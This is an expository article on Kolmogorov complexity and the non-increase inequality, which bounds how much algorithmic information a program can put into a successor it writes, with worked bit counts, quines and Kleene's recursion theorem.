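# How much algorithmic information a program can put into its own successor

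## Programs, outputs and shortest descriptions

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in a single string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Programs are strings too, so we can use this measure to ask precisely whether a program can contain more information than the program that wrote it.

Programs routinely write other programs, as when a compiler turns source code into machine code. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) describes a famous extreme case, a machine that John von Neumann designed for a grid of cells. It receives a description of itself, builds what the description specifies, and copies the description into the result. The offspring matches the parent, so it contains no more information. When the output differs from the program that wrote it, it is harder to tell which contains more. Their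 lengths don't settle the question, because ten lines of code can print a billion identical lines.

Ray Solomonoff in 1964, Andrey Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1966 independently arrived at a measure that ignores this kind of bulk. According to Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, Solomonoff wanted a theory of induction, Kolmogorov a theory of information and Chaitin a definition of randomness. The measure is named after Kolmogorov, although Solomonoff published first.

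### Universal machines and self-delimiting programs

The definition needs a computer, and the standard choice is a Turing machine, in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite list of rules. That list can be written as a string of bits. A universal machine reads such a string, then some input, and does what a machine with those rules would do with that input. A Python interpreter works similarly. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, compares the arrangement to a self-extracting archive, a file that contains the decompression program followed by the compressed data, so the recipient needs no special software.

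For this to work, the machine has to find where the rules stop and the data begin. A blank could mark the place, but it would be a third symbol beside 0 and 1 and would add information that the bit count leaves out. Self-delimiting programs make the blank unnecessary. The machine reads such a program from left to right, never backs up, and halts with its head on the program's last bit, without having read anything beyond it. No halting program can therefore be the beginning of a longer halting program, so these programs are also called "prefix-free".

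A small code from Bédard's notes, with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, has the same property. The stream 0111010110 can only be split into 0, 111, 0, 10, 110, and a reader can recognize each codeword as soon as its last bit arrives. With the codewords 10, 110, 1 and 0 instead, the stream 110 has three possible readings.

Chaitin's 1965 theory did not use self-delimiting programs. He writes in *Algorithmic Information Theory Some Recollections* (2007) that this bothered him, because he could not join two subroutines end to end without adding information about where one stopped and the other started. He switched to self-delimiting programs in 1974. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) also credits Leonid Levin and Péter Gács, who both published on the idea that year.

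### The shortest program for a string

Let U be a fixed universal machine that runs self-delimiting programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and halt. Three strings, each a million symbols long, illustrate this measure.

A program that prints a string of a million zeros can consist of a fixed part, "print 0 this many times", followed by the number 1,000,000, which has 20 binary digits. To make the number self-delimiting, we put 20 ones and a zero before its digits, so that the count of ones gives the number of digits to read. The encoded number takes 41 bits, so K of the string is at most 41 plus the length of the fixed part.

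The first million digits of pi look patternless if you only count how often each digit occurs, and a code that gives each digit four bits uses 4,000,000 bits for them. But a short program can compute them from the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …) and stop after the millionth digit. The program again consists of a fixed part and a 41-bit number. The series converges so slowly that the program would have to add up roughly 10^1,000,000 terms, which no physical computer could do. K does not depend on running time, unlike time-bounded complexity, a variant that limits the number of steps.

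A sequence of a million coin flips almost certainly has no pattern that would allow a much shorter program. The program has to contain the flips themselves, along with their number so that the machine stops reading in the right place. K is therefore at most 1,000,041 bits plus a fixed part, and for nearly every sequence of flips it is not far below that.

The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine also has y on a separate tape. Shen compares this program to a message describing x to a friend who already has y. The more y resembles x, the shorter the message. Let x be the million coin flips and y the same flips with every 0 and 1 swapped. Both K(x) and K(y) are around a million, but K(x|y) is tiny because the program only has to swap every bit. A short program is also enough to print the first million digits of pi when the machine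 has the first two million, since it only has to cut the longer string in half.

The length of the shortest program that turns one string into another can depend on which string it starts from. Turning a million coin flips into a million zeros takes a program of only a few bits ("replace everything by 0"), but the reverse still takes about a million bits, because the zeros supply only the length of the string.

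Let p be a starting program with K(p) = 1,000,000 bits, a value assumed for easy arithmetic. The text of p could be far longer, say eight million bits of source code with comments and repeated passages, because K(p) is the length of the shortest program that reproduces that text exactly.

### Changing the reference machine

K(x) depends on the choice of U, but by the invariance theorem, switching to another universal machine V changes it by at most a constant that depends only on U and V. Let r be a shortest program that prints x on V. Since U can imitate any machine, it can run a self-delimiting interpreter for V. Placing that interpreter before r gives a program that prints x on U and is longer than r by the length of the interpreter. K(x) on U therefore exceeds K(x) on V by at most that length, which is the same for every x. Swapping U and V in this argument gives the bound in the other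 direction.

Throughout the theory, a "constant" is a number of bits that depends on the machine and the fixed procedures but not on the string. It can be large. In a 1965 passage quoted by Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to disagree by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. The complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would then be practically the same on any reasonable machine. The theorem also covers unreasonable machines, for which the disagreement could be larger.

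An unreasonable universal machine is easy to build. Let W print p when the first bit of its program is 1, and run the rest of the program on U when it is 0. W is universal and adds one bit to the complexity of most strings, but p has a complexity of 1 bit on W instead of 1,000,000. The invariance theorem still holds because an interpreter for W has to contain p, so the constant between the two machines is about a million bits. Anyone who compares complexities therefore has to choose a machine first and use it throughout.

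Milovanov (2026) uses a construction of this type in *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*. His machine runs ordinary programs when they follow a fixed string of zeros, and it sends everything that starts with 1 to a specially built function. No fast (polynomial-time) procedure can use a list of all the incompressible strings for this machine to decide which programs halt, but earlier work found another universal machine for which one can. (Both results concern plain complexity, the older version without self-delimiting programs.) So some properties finer than an additive constant depend on the machine. Differences of a few hundred bits between two programs are not meaningful. In the example with p, the constant will be 1,000 bits, again by assumption.

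### Most strings have no short program

There are few short programs, so few strings can have a short program. For self-delimiting programs, at most 2^m strings have K(x) ≤ m, which can be proved quickly using coin tosses.

If U reads random bits from a fair coin, the chance that the tosses begin with a particular program of length L is 2^−L. No halting program is the beginning of another, so no sequence of tosses can begin with two of them, and the chances for all halting programs add up to at most 1. Counting only one shortest program for each string x gives the sum of 2^−K(x) over all strings, which is therefore also at most 1. Every string with K(x) ≤ m contributes at least 2^−m to this sum, so there are at most 2^m such strings.

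There are 2^n strings of n bits, and at most 2^(n−c) of them have K(x) ≤ n − c. So at most a fraction 2^−c of n-bit strings can be output by a program at least c bits shorter than the string. For c = 10 that is less than one string in a thousand, and for c = 20 it is less than one in a million. The chance that a sequence of a million fair coin flips has a complexity of 999,980 bits or less is therefore below one in a million.

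A string is incompressible if its complexity is close to its length or above it. The complexity is usually above the length, since, as *Complexity of complexity and strings with maximal plain and prefix Kolmogorov complexity* (2012) notes, K(x) is close to n + K(n) for most n-bit strings, where the K(n) term accounts for specifying the length. Among longer strings, few are as simple as p. For example, at most one in 2^1,000,000 strings of two million bits has a complexity of a million or less.

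### Two strings together

Write K(x,y) for the length of the shortest program that prints both x and y, in a form that keeps them apart. The chain rule bounds it:

K(x,y) ≤ K(x) + K(y|x) + constant

The proof constructs a program that prints the pair x and y. It consists of a short fixed routine, then a shortest program for x, then a shortest program that prints y when given x. The routine runs the program for x, keeps the result, runs the program for y with x available, and prints the pair. No separator is necessary, because both programs are self-delimiting. The routine is the same for every x and y, and its length is the constant. In plain complexity, the combined program would also have to encode where the program for x ends, which takes about 40 extra bits if that program is a million bits long.

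The information in a pair is at most the information in x plus whatever y adds once x is available. Suppose q is a revised version of p, and the revisions take 5,000 bits to describe to a machine that has p. On its own, q may be about as complex as p, but the pair's complexity is still at most 1,000,000 + 5,000 + 1,000 = 1,006,000 bits, far less than two million. If y equals x, the second copy adds only a constant number of bits.

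The exact version of the chain rule, which Doubrovinski lists among the standard facts, is that K(x,y) equals K(x) plus the complexity of y given a shortest program for x, up to a constant. A shortest program for x contains slightly more information than x, because its length is K(x). But anyone with x and K(x) can recover such a program by running all programs of that length in parallel until one prints x. Specifying K(p) takes 41 bits, so for p the bound in the chain rule overshoots by at most 41 bits and a constant.

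### Bounding K without computing it

No program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose one did. A search built around it could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first string whose complexity exceeds 1,000,000. If the supposed program and the search loop together take 600,000 bits, and the number 1,000,000 adds 41, the whole search program is 600,041 bits long. But it prints a string that was chosen because no program of a million bits or fewer can print it, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a longer program for K if the threshold is raised. The number of bits needed to write the threshold grows only with its number of digits, so the threshold can always be made larger than the length of the whole search program.

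The obstacle to computing K(x) is the halting problem, the absence of any general method for telling whether a program will ever stop. One can run all programs in parallel, a few more steps each round, and record the shortest that has printed x so far. Its length never increases and reaches K(x) after finitely many rounds. But one can't in general tell when this has happened, since a shorter program that is still running may yet print x.

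Upper bounds, by contrast, are easy to prove, because K(x) is at most the length of any program that prints x. If a compression tool reduces the text of p to 1,300,000 bits and the decompressor takes 200,000 bits, then K(p) is at most 1,500,000 plus a constant, and anyone can check this by running the decompressor.

Chaitin showed that any formal theory that proves only true statements has a limit above which it cannot prove a lower bound on the complexity of any particular string. Shen roughly estimates that this limit is at most 100,000 bits for the usual theories, including set theory. If that is right, nobody could prove in set theory that K(p) is as high as 1,000,000, so that figure has to be an assumption. The complexity of a sequence of a million coin flips almost certainly exceeds the limit tenfold, but set theory cannot prove this for any particular sequence.

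For programs that write programs, this handicap matters less than it seems to. The non-increase inequality, which limits how far a computation can raise K, is an upper bound, and an upper bound can be proved by exhibiting one program of the right length. Lower bounds are needed only to show that a new program contains more information than the old one. The counting argument can supply them for most strings of a given length, but not for a string chosen in advance.

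## Proving the inequality and finding its constant

The non-increase inequality limits how much information a computation can add to a string. If f is a computable function that produces an output for the string x, then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + constant

Here K(f) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints a text for f, meaning source code that computes f(x) from any x. Many texts compute the same function, and K(f) is the minimum over all of them. *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019) instead uses the length of the shortest interpreter program that makes the universal machine behave like a machine for f. If those interpreter programs are also self-delimiting, the two definitions agree up to a constant.

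### A program for f(x)

The proof constructs a program that prints f(x). Let f* be a shortest program that prints a text for f, and let x* be a shortest program that prints x. Join them and put a fixed decoder d in front. The machine U reads d, f* and x* from left to right, and d makes it do the following:

1. Run f* and store the text that it prints.
2. Run x* and store x.
3. Run the stored text on x, print the result and halt.

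Since f* and x* are self-delimiting, no separator is needed, and the joined program is self-delimiting too. Its length is K(x) + K(f) plus the length of the decoder d, and K(f(x)) can't be larger than that. The decoder is the same for every f and x, so its length is the additive constant.

The proof doesn't depend on how long f runs or whether it halts on other inputs. If f is a code optimizer with K(f) = 20,000 bits, then K(f(p)) is at most 1,000,000 + 20,000 + 1,000 = 1,021,000 bits. This bound holds even if the new program is ten times as long as p or runs a thousand times as fast.

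### Fixed and changing functions

If f is fixed throughout an argument, we can build it into the decoder and absorb K(f) into the constant, so K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + c, where c depends on f. Shen proves this version, for plain complexity, in one line. The proof uses a machine V that runs a program on U and then applies f to the output. Any program that prints x on U prints f(x) on V, and by the invariance theorem, the complexity of f(x) on U exceeds its complexity on V by at most a constant.

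Each f has such a constant, but no single constant works for all f. If y is a sequence of a million coin flips and f ignores its input and prints y, then f(0) has about a million bits of complexity, while the string 0 has almost none. The full inequality still holds, because K(f) is also about a million. If we left out K(f) while letting f vary, we could wrongly conclude that y is simple. Doubrovinski therefore lets the constant absorb K(f) only when the statement explicitly fixes f.

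*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) uses a function that runs a machine M, counts its steps and prints the count when M halts. The function is the same for every M, so the complexity of the running time is at most K(M) plus a constant that doesn't depend on M. If p halts, it may take an enormous number of steps, but with our constant that number has a complexity of at most 1,001,000 bits. So p can't halt after exactly r steps if r is, for example, an incompressible number with two million binary digits.

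### Early statements

Authors seldom credit the inequality to anyone, probably because the version with f fixed follows so quickly from the invariance theorem. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, credits that theorem to both Solomonoff and Kolmogorov. Solomonoff's work went almost unnoticed until Kolmogorov cited it, according to Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*

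The 1960s theory used plain complexity. *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (Kolmogorov, 1968), a translation of his 1965 paper, presented the algorithmic approach alongside a combinatorial and a probabilistic one. Zvonkin and Levin surveyed the theory in *The Complexity of Finite Objects* (1970). The form of the inequality that adds only K(f) and a constant requires self-delimiting programs. Chaitin developed the theory of such programs in a 1975 paper, which became the basis for a chapter of his book *Algorithmic Information Theory* (1987).

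The standard textbook is *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* lists the inequality, including the K(f) term, among the basic properties of K and refers to the textbook's 1997 edition for proofs. *Kolmogorov Complexity and the Garden of Eden Theorem* (2012) gives the version for fixed f and calls it a simple consequence of the definition.

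Shen also uses the fixed-f version as an axiom, under the name "conservation of information". His other axioms require that a computation can approximate the complexity from above, and that the number of strings with complexity below n is 2^n up to a constant factor. Any measure that satisfies all of these axioms agrees with plain complexity up to a constant. The proof applies conservation of information to a shortest program q for x. The universal machine is a computable function that turns q into x, so x can be at most a constant more complex than q. Shen derives from the same axioms that the complexity of q is at most its length plus a constant.

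### The missing marker in plain complexity

Plain complexity, written C(x), does not require programs to be self-delimiting, so when a program for f is followed by a program for x, we need to mark the boundary between them. The program for x needs no end marker because it ends where the input ends. We can mark the boundary by stating the length of the program for f in advance. For the optimizer this length is 20,000, which takes 31 bits to state in the self-delimiting code for numbers.

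In general the marker costs about twice the logarithm of the length. If l is the length of a program for f, the plain version in Gács's notes is

C(f(x)) ≤ C(x) + l + 2 log l + constant

with logarithms to base 2. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff mark the boundary more wastefully, by padding the program for f to twice its length. That would turn 20,000 bits into 40,001, but they keep f fixed, so the waste disappears into their constant.

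A better code can shrink the logarithmic term, but a counting argument from Gács shows that no code can remove it. A string of n bits can be cut in two at n + 1 places, so there are more than n·2^n pairs (a, b) with a total length of n. There are too few short programs to describe them all, so some pair must have C(a,b) of at least n + log n − 1. But C(a) + C(b) is at most n plus a constant, because any string can serve as its own description. To apply this to functions, let f put a in front of its input, so that f(b) is the pair (a, b). A text for f needs only a and a short routine. The complexity of f(b) then exceeds the sum of the complexities of f and b by at least log n minus a constant, and this gap grows beyond any fixed constant as n increases.

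Prefix complexity avoids the extra term because K(x) and K(f) already include the bits that mark where a program ends. Gács shows that K(x) is at most C(x) + 2 log C(x) plus a constant, so for a string whose plain complexity is a million bits, K(x) exceeds C(x) by at most about 40 bits plus a constant. The prefix inequality is easier to use, especially when joining many programs, but it doesn't make the output any simpler.

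### When f and x share material

The sum K(x) + K(f) counts twice whatever x and f have in common. A sharper form avoids this:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x,f) + constant

K(x,f) is the complexity of x and a text for f together, and a fixed routine can apply f to x once it has both. By the chain rule, K(x,f) is at most K(x) + K(f) plus a constant, so a bound using K(x,f) is at most a constant looser than one using the sum, and it can be far tighter.

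Suppose a code generator g has a complexity of 400,000 bits, mostly from a library that p also contains. Given p, 10,000 bits are then enough to specify g. The sum gives a bound of 1,401,000 bits on K(g(p)). With the joint form, K(p,g) is at most 1,000,000 + 10,000 + 1,000 bits, and applying g adds another 1,000, so the bound is 1,012,000 bits. In the extreme case, the program x transforms itself, and the bound is K(x) plus a constant.

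Another form concerns the difference between input and output:

K(f(x)|x) ≤ K(f) + constant

The proof is the same as before but without x*, since the machine already has x on its separate tape. Given p, 21,000 bits are enough to specify the optimizer's output, even if nobody knows K(p). The conditional form is therefore the one to use for asking how much a transformation has added. The joint form is better for asking how much the output contains in total, and the plain sum is for cases where we only have separate bounds on K(x) and K(f). All three forms remain valid if every program also has access to some common background z, such as a standard library, as *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out for the basic inequality.

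K(f(x)|x) can be much smaller than K(f). If the optimizer f finds nothing to improve and returns p unchanged, K(f(p)|p) is only a constant, however elaborate the optimizer is. *An additivity theorem for plain Kolmogorov complexity* (Bauwens and Shen, 2011) shows that K(y|x) isn't quite equal to the complexity of the simplest program that turns x into y. A conditional program only has to be self-delimiting for a machine that has x, and x may help the machine find the program's end.

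Their example cuts a random string of n bits in two, where n is a power of 2 and so takes few bits to specify. Given n and the first piece x, the machine can compute the length of the second piece y. A program that has to mark its own end without x can't get the length this way. The gap is at least log n − 2 log log n bits, minus a constant. For a string of about a million bits, that is about 11 bits before subtracting the constant, so it has no practical effect on our example.

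### Losing information

The inequality gives no lower bound on K(f(x)), since a function that maps every input to 0 can remove nearly all of the input's complexity.

If f is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, it can't lose much. Given f(x), a program can run f on all possible inputs in parallel until one of them produces f(x), and that input must be x. This search needs only a text for f and a fixed routine. So the inequality also applies in reverse:

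K(x) ≤ K(f(x)) + K(f) + constant

If the optimizer were injective, K(f(p)) would lie between 979,000 and 1,021,000 bits, assuming that the constant of 1,000 also covers the search routine. Gács gives the example of an injective function that writes every bit of a string twice, which doubles the string's length but changes its complexity by at most a constant. Encryption with a fixed key is also injective. The encrypted text may look like noise, but it is at most as complex as the original plus the key and the encryption program.

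An optimizer that deletes comments isn't injective, because it gives the same output for programs that differ only in their comments. The amount of information such a function can lose depends on how many inputs share an output. *Kolmogorov Complexity and the Garden of Eden Theorem* lists these inputs, so that the output and a position in the list identify the input x. If f cuts the last ten bits off a string, 1,024 inputs share each output. The position then takes ten bits, so the loss is at most ten bits plus a constant.

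Processing x with a function f also can't make it much more informative about another string y. Gács proves that K(y|f(x)) is at least K(y|x) − K(f) minus a constant, since anyone who has x and a program for f can compute f(x) and then use it to produce y. Levin's *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* develops a related law for mutual information, which also covers processing with random numbers.

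The data-processing inequality for random variables looks similar but bounds a different quantity. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries no more mutual information about X than Y does. Mutual information is an average over a probability distribution, and the inequality doesn't count the information in the function that turns Y into Z. The function that prints the same million coin flips for every input has an output with zero entropy, since the output is certain in advance, but a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits. The two measures agree on average, up to a constant, according to the online notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015). But that constant includes the length of a decoder for the distribution, and here the decoder has to contain all the flips.

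### The constant in bits

To find the constant's value, someone has to choose a machine and write the decoder. John Tromp designed the binary lambda calculus as a machine for this kind of work and described it in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (2006). *Very Simple Chaitin Machines for Concrete AIT* reports that Tromp was responding to Chaitin, who had called pure lambda calculus beautifully elegant but too slow to use.

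In lambda calculus everything is a function. A term is a variable, a function λM with body M, or an application M N of one term to another. Variables are numbers, where 1 stands for the argument of the innermost λ around it and 2 for that of the next one out. Tromp uses a self-delimiting code that writes λ as 00, an application as 01, and the variable i as i ones followed by a zero. The identity function λ1 is therefore 0010.

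The universal machine U reads one encoded term from the start of its input and applies it to the rest. U is itself a term, 232 bits long. The table gives other sizes from Tromp's page *Binary Lambda Calculus*, each of which comes from an explicit program.

| What the program does | Bits |
|---|---|
| Copy the input, so that C(x) ≤ length of x + 4 | 4 |
| Print x twice when given x | 66 |
| Read x in self-delimiting form when given its length | 188 |
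| Combine programs for x and for y given a shortest program for x | 657 |
| Interpret the minimal programming language Brainfuck | 829 |

The decoder for the non-increase inequality is short in this notation: λ f (U 1). It takes the rest of the input as its argument, has U run it as a program, and applies f to the result. The λ takes 2 bits, the two applications take 4, the variable takes 2 and U takes 232. That makes 240 bits, plus the length of f as an encoded term:

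K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + length of f + 240

The same term also works for plain complexity. No separate marker is necessary there, because the code for f already shows where f ends.

For example, let f put a 0 in front of a string. Tromp represents a string as a pair of its first bit and the rest, and the pair of M and N is λ 1 M N. The bit 0 is λλ2. So f is λλ 1 (λλ2) 2, or 00000101100000110110 in binary, which is 20 bits long. Adding a 0 to the front of any string therefore raises its complexity by at most 260 bits. We can save six bits by merging f with the decoder into the term λλ 1 (λλ2) (U 2), which is 254 bits long. A shorter program may exist.

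The doubling function takes 66 bits, so the complexity of xx is at most the complexity of x plus 306 bits. For plain complexity, the table also gives a bound of the length of x plus 66 bits. The first bound is better only when the shortest program for x is more than 240 bits shorter than x.

Nearly all of the 240 bits encode the copy of U that the decoder needs to run the program for x. A machine W can have this step built in. If the first bit of its input is 0, W runs the rest on U. If the first bit is 1, W runs two further programs by these same rules, one that prints a text for f and one that prints x, and then applies f to x. W is universal, and on W the constant in the inequality is a single bit. So the constant depends mostly on how a machine encodes its programs.

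Chaitin's machines use LISP, a programming language whose programs are nested lists, and they have larger constants for other theorems. *The Limits of Mathematics* gives N + 4,872 as the limit on lower bounds that a formal system of complexity N can prove. *An Invitation to Algorithmic Information Theory* shows that such a system can determine at most N + 15,328 bits of the halting probability (the chance that a random program halts). One LISP program of 916 characters, at eight bits each, accounts for 7,328 of the 15,328 bits. The 1,000 bits in the example with p are reasonable for a machine between Tromp's and Chaitin's.

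For a program like p, 1,000 bits are a tenth of a percent of K(p) and hardly matter, but they matter a lot for short strings. On Tromp's machine any string has a plain complexity of at most its length plus 4, so the non-increase inequality gives no tighter bound unless f(x) is more than 236 bits longer than C(x) and f together. The constant also matters when the difference is small. If someone reports that a 300-bit transformation raised the complexity of p by 900 bits, we can't refute the claim with an inequality whose constant is 1,000. And if we apply the inequality a thousand times in a row, the constants alone add up to a million bits, as much as K(p).

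## Applying the inequality to a program that writes its successor

When a program writes its successor, the function in the non-increase inequality is the universal reference machine U. Let p be a closed program, meaning it is deterministic and receives no input or random bits after it starts. It prints its successor, a program q that runs next. U turns p into q, and since U is the same for every p, the length of its description is part of the additive constant.

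If p is a self-delimiting program for U, then p is one of the programs that print q, and the shortest of them can't be longer than p:

K(q) ≤ |p|

Here |p| is the length of p in bits, and the bound has no constant. We get another bound from a shortest program for the text of p. A fixed procedure in front of it recovers p, runs p on U and prints the result, so

K(q) ≤ K(p) + constant

In our example, p is 8,000,000 bits long and K(p) is 1,000,000. The length bound allows q a complexity of up to 8,000,000 bits, while the bound from K(p) allows only 1,001,000. The length bound is tighter only when p is almost incompressible. K(p) exceeds |p| by at most a constant, because a fixed procedure can run p on U, record every bit of p that U reads, and print those bits instead of the output.

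On Tromp's lambda calculus machine, we can write the procedure that runs p as the term (λλ 2 (2 1)) U, which runs its input as a program and then runs the result. The term takes 250 bits, 232 of them for U, so C(q) is at most C(p) + 250 for plain complexity.

### Text and behaviour

K(q) measures the text of q, including its variable names and comments, which someone who only cares about what q does may want to ignore. Hutter (2000), in *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms*, points out that the complexity of a program's text even includes dead code, which never affects the output. As an alternative, he considers the length of the shortest program that computes the same function as a given program p. This is p's behavioural complexity, B(p).

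B(p) is harder to work with than K(p). We can find better and better upper bounds on K(p) by running programs and seeing which print p. For B(p), we would have to confirm that two programs agree on every input, and no general method can do that. Hutter's substitute counts only programs that can be proved equivalent to p, so we can approximate it from above by searching through all proofs.

A reader's comment under the blog post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* gives a behavioural form of the successor bound:

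B(q) ≤ B(p) + constant

To prove it, let p′ be a shortest program that behaves like p. Since p prints q, p′ prints the exact text of q too. A fixed wrapper can run p′, store q, and then run q on any input. The wrapped program behaves like q and is only a constant longer than p′.

This works only if writing q is part of the behaviour that p′ has to match. The post is about programs that make predictions, and the commenter notes that p would then have to both predict a sequence and print q. Suppose p answers 0 to every question but also stores a million coin flips, which it writes into its successor. The successor answers question number i with flip number i. If only the answers count as behaviour, B(p) is tiny and B(q) is about a million bits, so the inequality fails. If writing q counts too, p′ has to contain the flips, and B(p) is also about a million bits.

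Dead code can't help p write a more complex successor. Suppose stripping p's comments reduces its complexity to 700,000 bits. The stripped program still prints q, so K(q) is at most 701,000 bits. If p copies its own comments into q, they aren't dead code, because stripping them would change what p prints.

### Where the program ends

Few real programs run on a bare universal machine. If p is written in Python, we have to add the length of a Python interpreter for U to |p| to get a bound on K(q). That length is a constant, but a full interpreter could easily be longer than p.

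Libraries raise a similar problem. Suppose p loads a library with a complexity of 400,000 bits, unrelated to anything in p, and prints a successor q that includes both the library's full text and p's own text. K(q) is then about 1,400,000 bits, which is above the limit of 1,001,000 because the library is counted in q but not in p. The limit applies only to closed programs, and p isn't closed because it reads the library. We can treat p and the library together as the starting program, with a complexity of up to 1,401,000 bits. Or we can make the library L available to both programs, in which case K(q|L) exceeds K(p|L) by at most a constant.

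Another commenter under *Contra Anton* applies this to a program that consults Wikipedia. Either the program includes Wikipedia and everyone who might edit it, or its Kolmogorov complexity doesn't fully capture what it can do.

The same question comes up for machines that build copies of themselves. *Theoretical Background*, a chapter on self-replicating machines, describes a design by von Neumann in which a machine floats in a sea of spare parts and assembles a duplicate from them. The chapter notes that the machine doesn't have to make these parts, which are already fairly sophisticated. In its extreme example, a robot completes a "copy" of itself just by inserting a fuse into another robot. Nearly all the information in that copy was already in the parts. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) makes the similar point that a file doesn't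 copy itself, since the operating system provides the copy command.

Even the laws of a simulated world can supply information. Doubrovinski shows this with a model in which an object consists of a tape and a machine. The world's rule contains a key w, a string of L bits. An object has offspring only if its machine is identical to w, in which case it has two, each with the same tape and machine.

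If L is a million, only one in 2^1,000,000 possible machines reproduces, and for most keys the working machine has a complexity of nearly a million bits. But the rule contains w, so someone who has the rule needs only a constant number of bits to specify the machine. The numbers of offspring and working machines are the same for every key, so we can't use them to determine whether the information came from the object or from the rule.

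A rule can also do all the copying by itself, however complex the pattern being copied. In one such rule, each cell of a grid is 0 or 1, and at each step it becomes 1 if the sum of its four neighbours is odd and 0 if it is even. Over two steps, the contributions from "left, then up" and "up, then left" come from the same cell and cancel. Only the cells two places away in a straight line still count, so two steps work like one step with neighbours at distance two. Four steps work like one step at distance four, and so on. Once this distance is well above the size of the starting pattern, four separate copies appear, and at suitable later times there are 16, 64 and more.

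Doubrovinski therefore proposes to test an object by changing it. A self-reproducer consists of code and a machine. Its offspring inherit changes to the code but not to the machine, because the parent builds their machine from the code. Removing the machine stops the code from multiplying. Under the odd-or-even rule, any piece of a pattern keeps multiplying without the rest, so no pattern passes the test. Doubrovinski conjectures that von Neumann's construction passes, but has not proved it.

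If the rest of the grid is empty, the content of a region at a later time is determined by the starting pattern, the rule, and the numbers that specify the region and the time. The complexity of that content is therefore at most the sum of the complexities of these items plus a constant.

### How a program can print its own source

A program that prints its own text may seem to require an infinite regress, since it would have to contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on. The following instruction avoids this:

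Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotes: "Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotes:"

Anyone who follows it writes down exactly that line. The phrase occurs once as an instruction and once as data, and the instruction uses the data twice. Self-printing programs, called quines, work the same way, and so does von Neumann's self-reproducing machine. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the early history of such machines, points out that von Neumann's machine both follows and copies its tape.

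*Machine Self-Reference*, a web page by the computer scientist John Case, illustrates the idea with a transparent robot that stands between a mirror and a board. The robot sees its own mechanism in the mirror and copies it onto the board. The complete description is on the board, so the robot doesn't have to contain it.

Kleene's second recursion theorem extends this from printing to any computation that a program might perform on its own text. Let f be a computable function that turns every program text into another program text. The theorem says that some program e behaves exactly like f(e). It can be constructed in three steps:

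1. For any text x, let D(x) be the program "run x with x as its input, then run the program that this prints". Writing down D(x) is easy, even if running it would take forever.
2. Let v be a program that prints f(D(x)) when given x.
3. Let e be D(v). When e runs, it runs v on v. This prints f(D(v)), which is f(e), because D(v) is e. Then e runs f(e).

If f(x) is a program that prints x, then e prints its own source. If f(x) is a program that checks x for errors and prints a corrected version, then e does the same with its own source. The method works even if the programming language has no command for reading a program's own code (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture).

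The program e consists of v and a fixed routine, and v consists of f and another fixed routine, so K(e) is at most K(f) plus a constant. A program that has to work from its own source can therefore be written so that it is at most a constant more complex than the procedure it applies to that source.

An exact copy gains nothing, because q and p are the same string. A thousand copies gain very little. Specifying the number 1,000 takes 21 bits, so the collection has a complexity of at most 1,001,021 bits, although the complexities of the individual copies add up to a billion. Doubrovinski uses this difference to measure proliferation. The information the copies share grows by roughly K(p) with each new copy, so it grows without limit for a complex object and hardly at all for a trivial one.

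K is also the same whether a machine is copied directly or rebuilt from a description. Doubrovinski compares a rule that copies the parent's machine with one that builds the offspring's machine from the first bits of the tape. If the parent's machine matches its tape, both rules produce the same family tree, so every measure of complexity computed from that tree has the same value. But if we damage the parent's machine, the offspring inherit the damage only under the copying rule.

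### What p cannot print

The bound K(q) ≤ 1,001,000 rules out nearly all strings slightly longer than 1,001,000 bits. There are 2^1,001,100 strings of 1,001,100 bits, and at most 2^1,001,000 strings of any length have a complexity of 1,001,000 bits or less. So all the closed programs with a complexity of a million bits or less can together output at most a fraction 2^−100 of the strings of that length, less than one in 10^30, and p, being deterministic, prints only one string.

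Suppose somebody flips a coin 10,000 times after p is finished and appends the results to p. The complexity of the new text is almost certainly about 1,010,000 bits, so p could not have printed it. Of course p can print 10,000 bits that look random, using a pseudorandom number generator. But those bits are determined by the text of p, and this leads to a sharper bound:

K(q|p) ≤ constant

Anyone who has p can run it and get q. If p generates an encryption key for its successor, anyone with the text of p and enough computing time can recover the key, however long it is.

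### Singling out a string and listing all strings

A short program can print a list of all strings of 1,001,100 bits. The program consists of a fixed part and the number 1,001,100, which takes 41 bits. The list as a whole is very simple, even though it includes every program of that length, nearly all of them more complex than p.

There is no contradiction, because printing a list that contains q is much easier than printing q alone. If q is number i on a list S, then

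K(q) ≤ K(S) + K(i) + constant

The program p can print a text that contains every possible successor, but this doesn't help unless something also picks out the right one. For most strings on the complete list, the position i takes about as many bits as the string itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* illustrates the difference with the universe. A program that simulates the entire history of the universe might need only the laws of physics, which he assumes take 500 bits for the sake of illustration. A program that prints just the Earth needs far more bits, because it also has to specify where the Earth is. He argues that in a sufficiently large universe with many quantum branches, this takes about as many bits as listing the positions of all the Earth's atoms.

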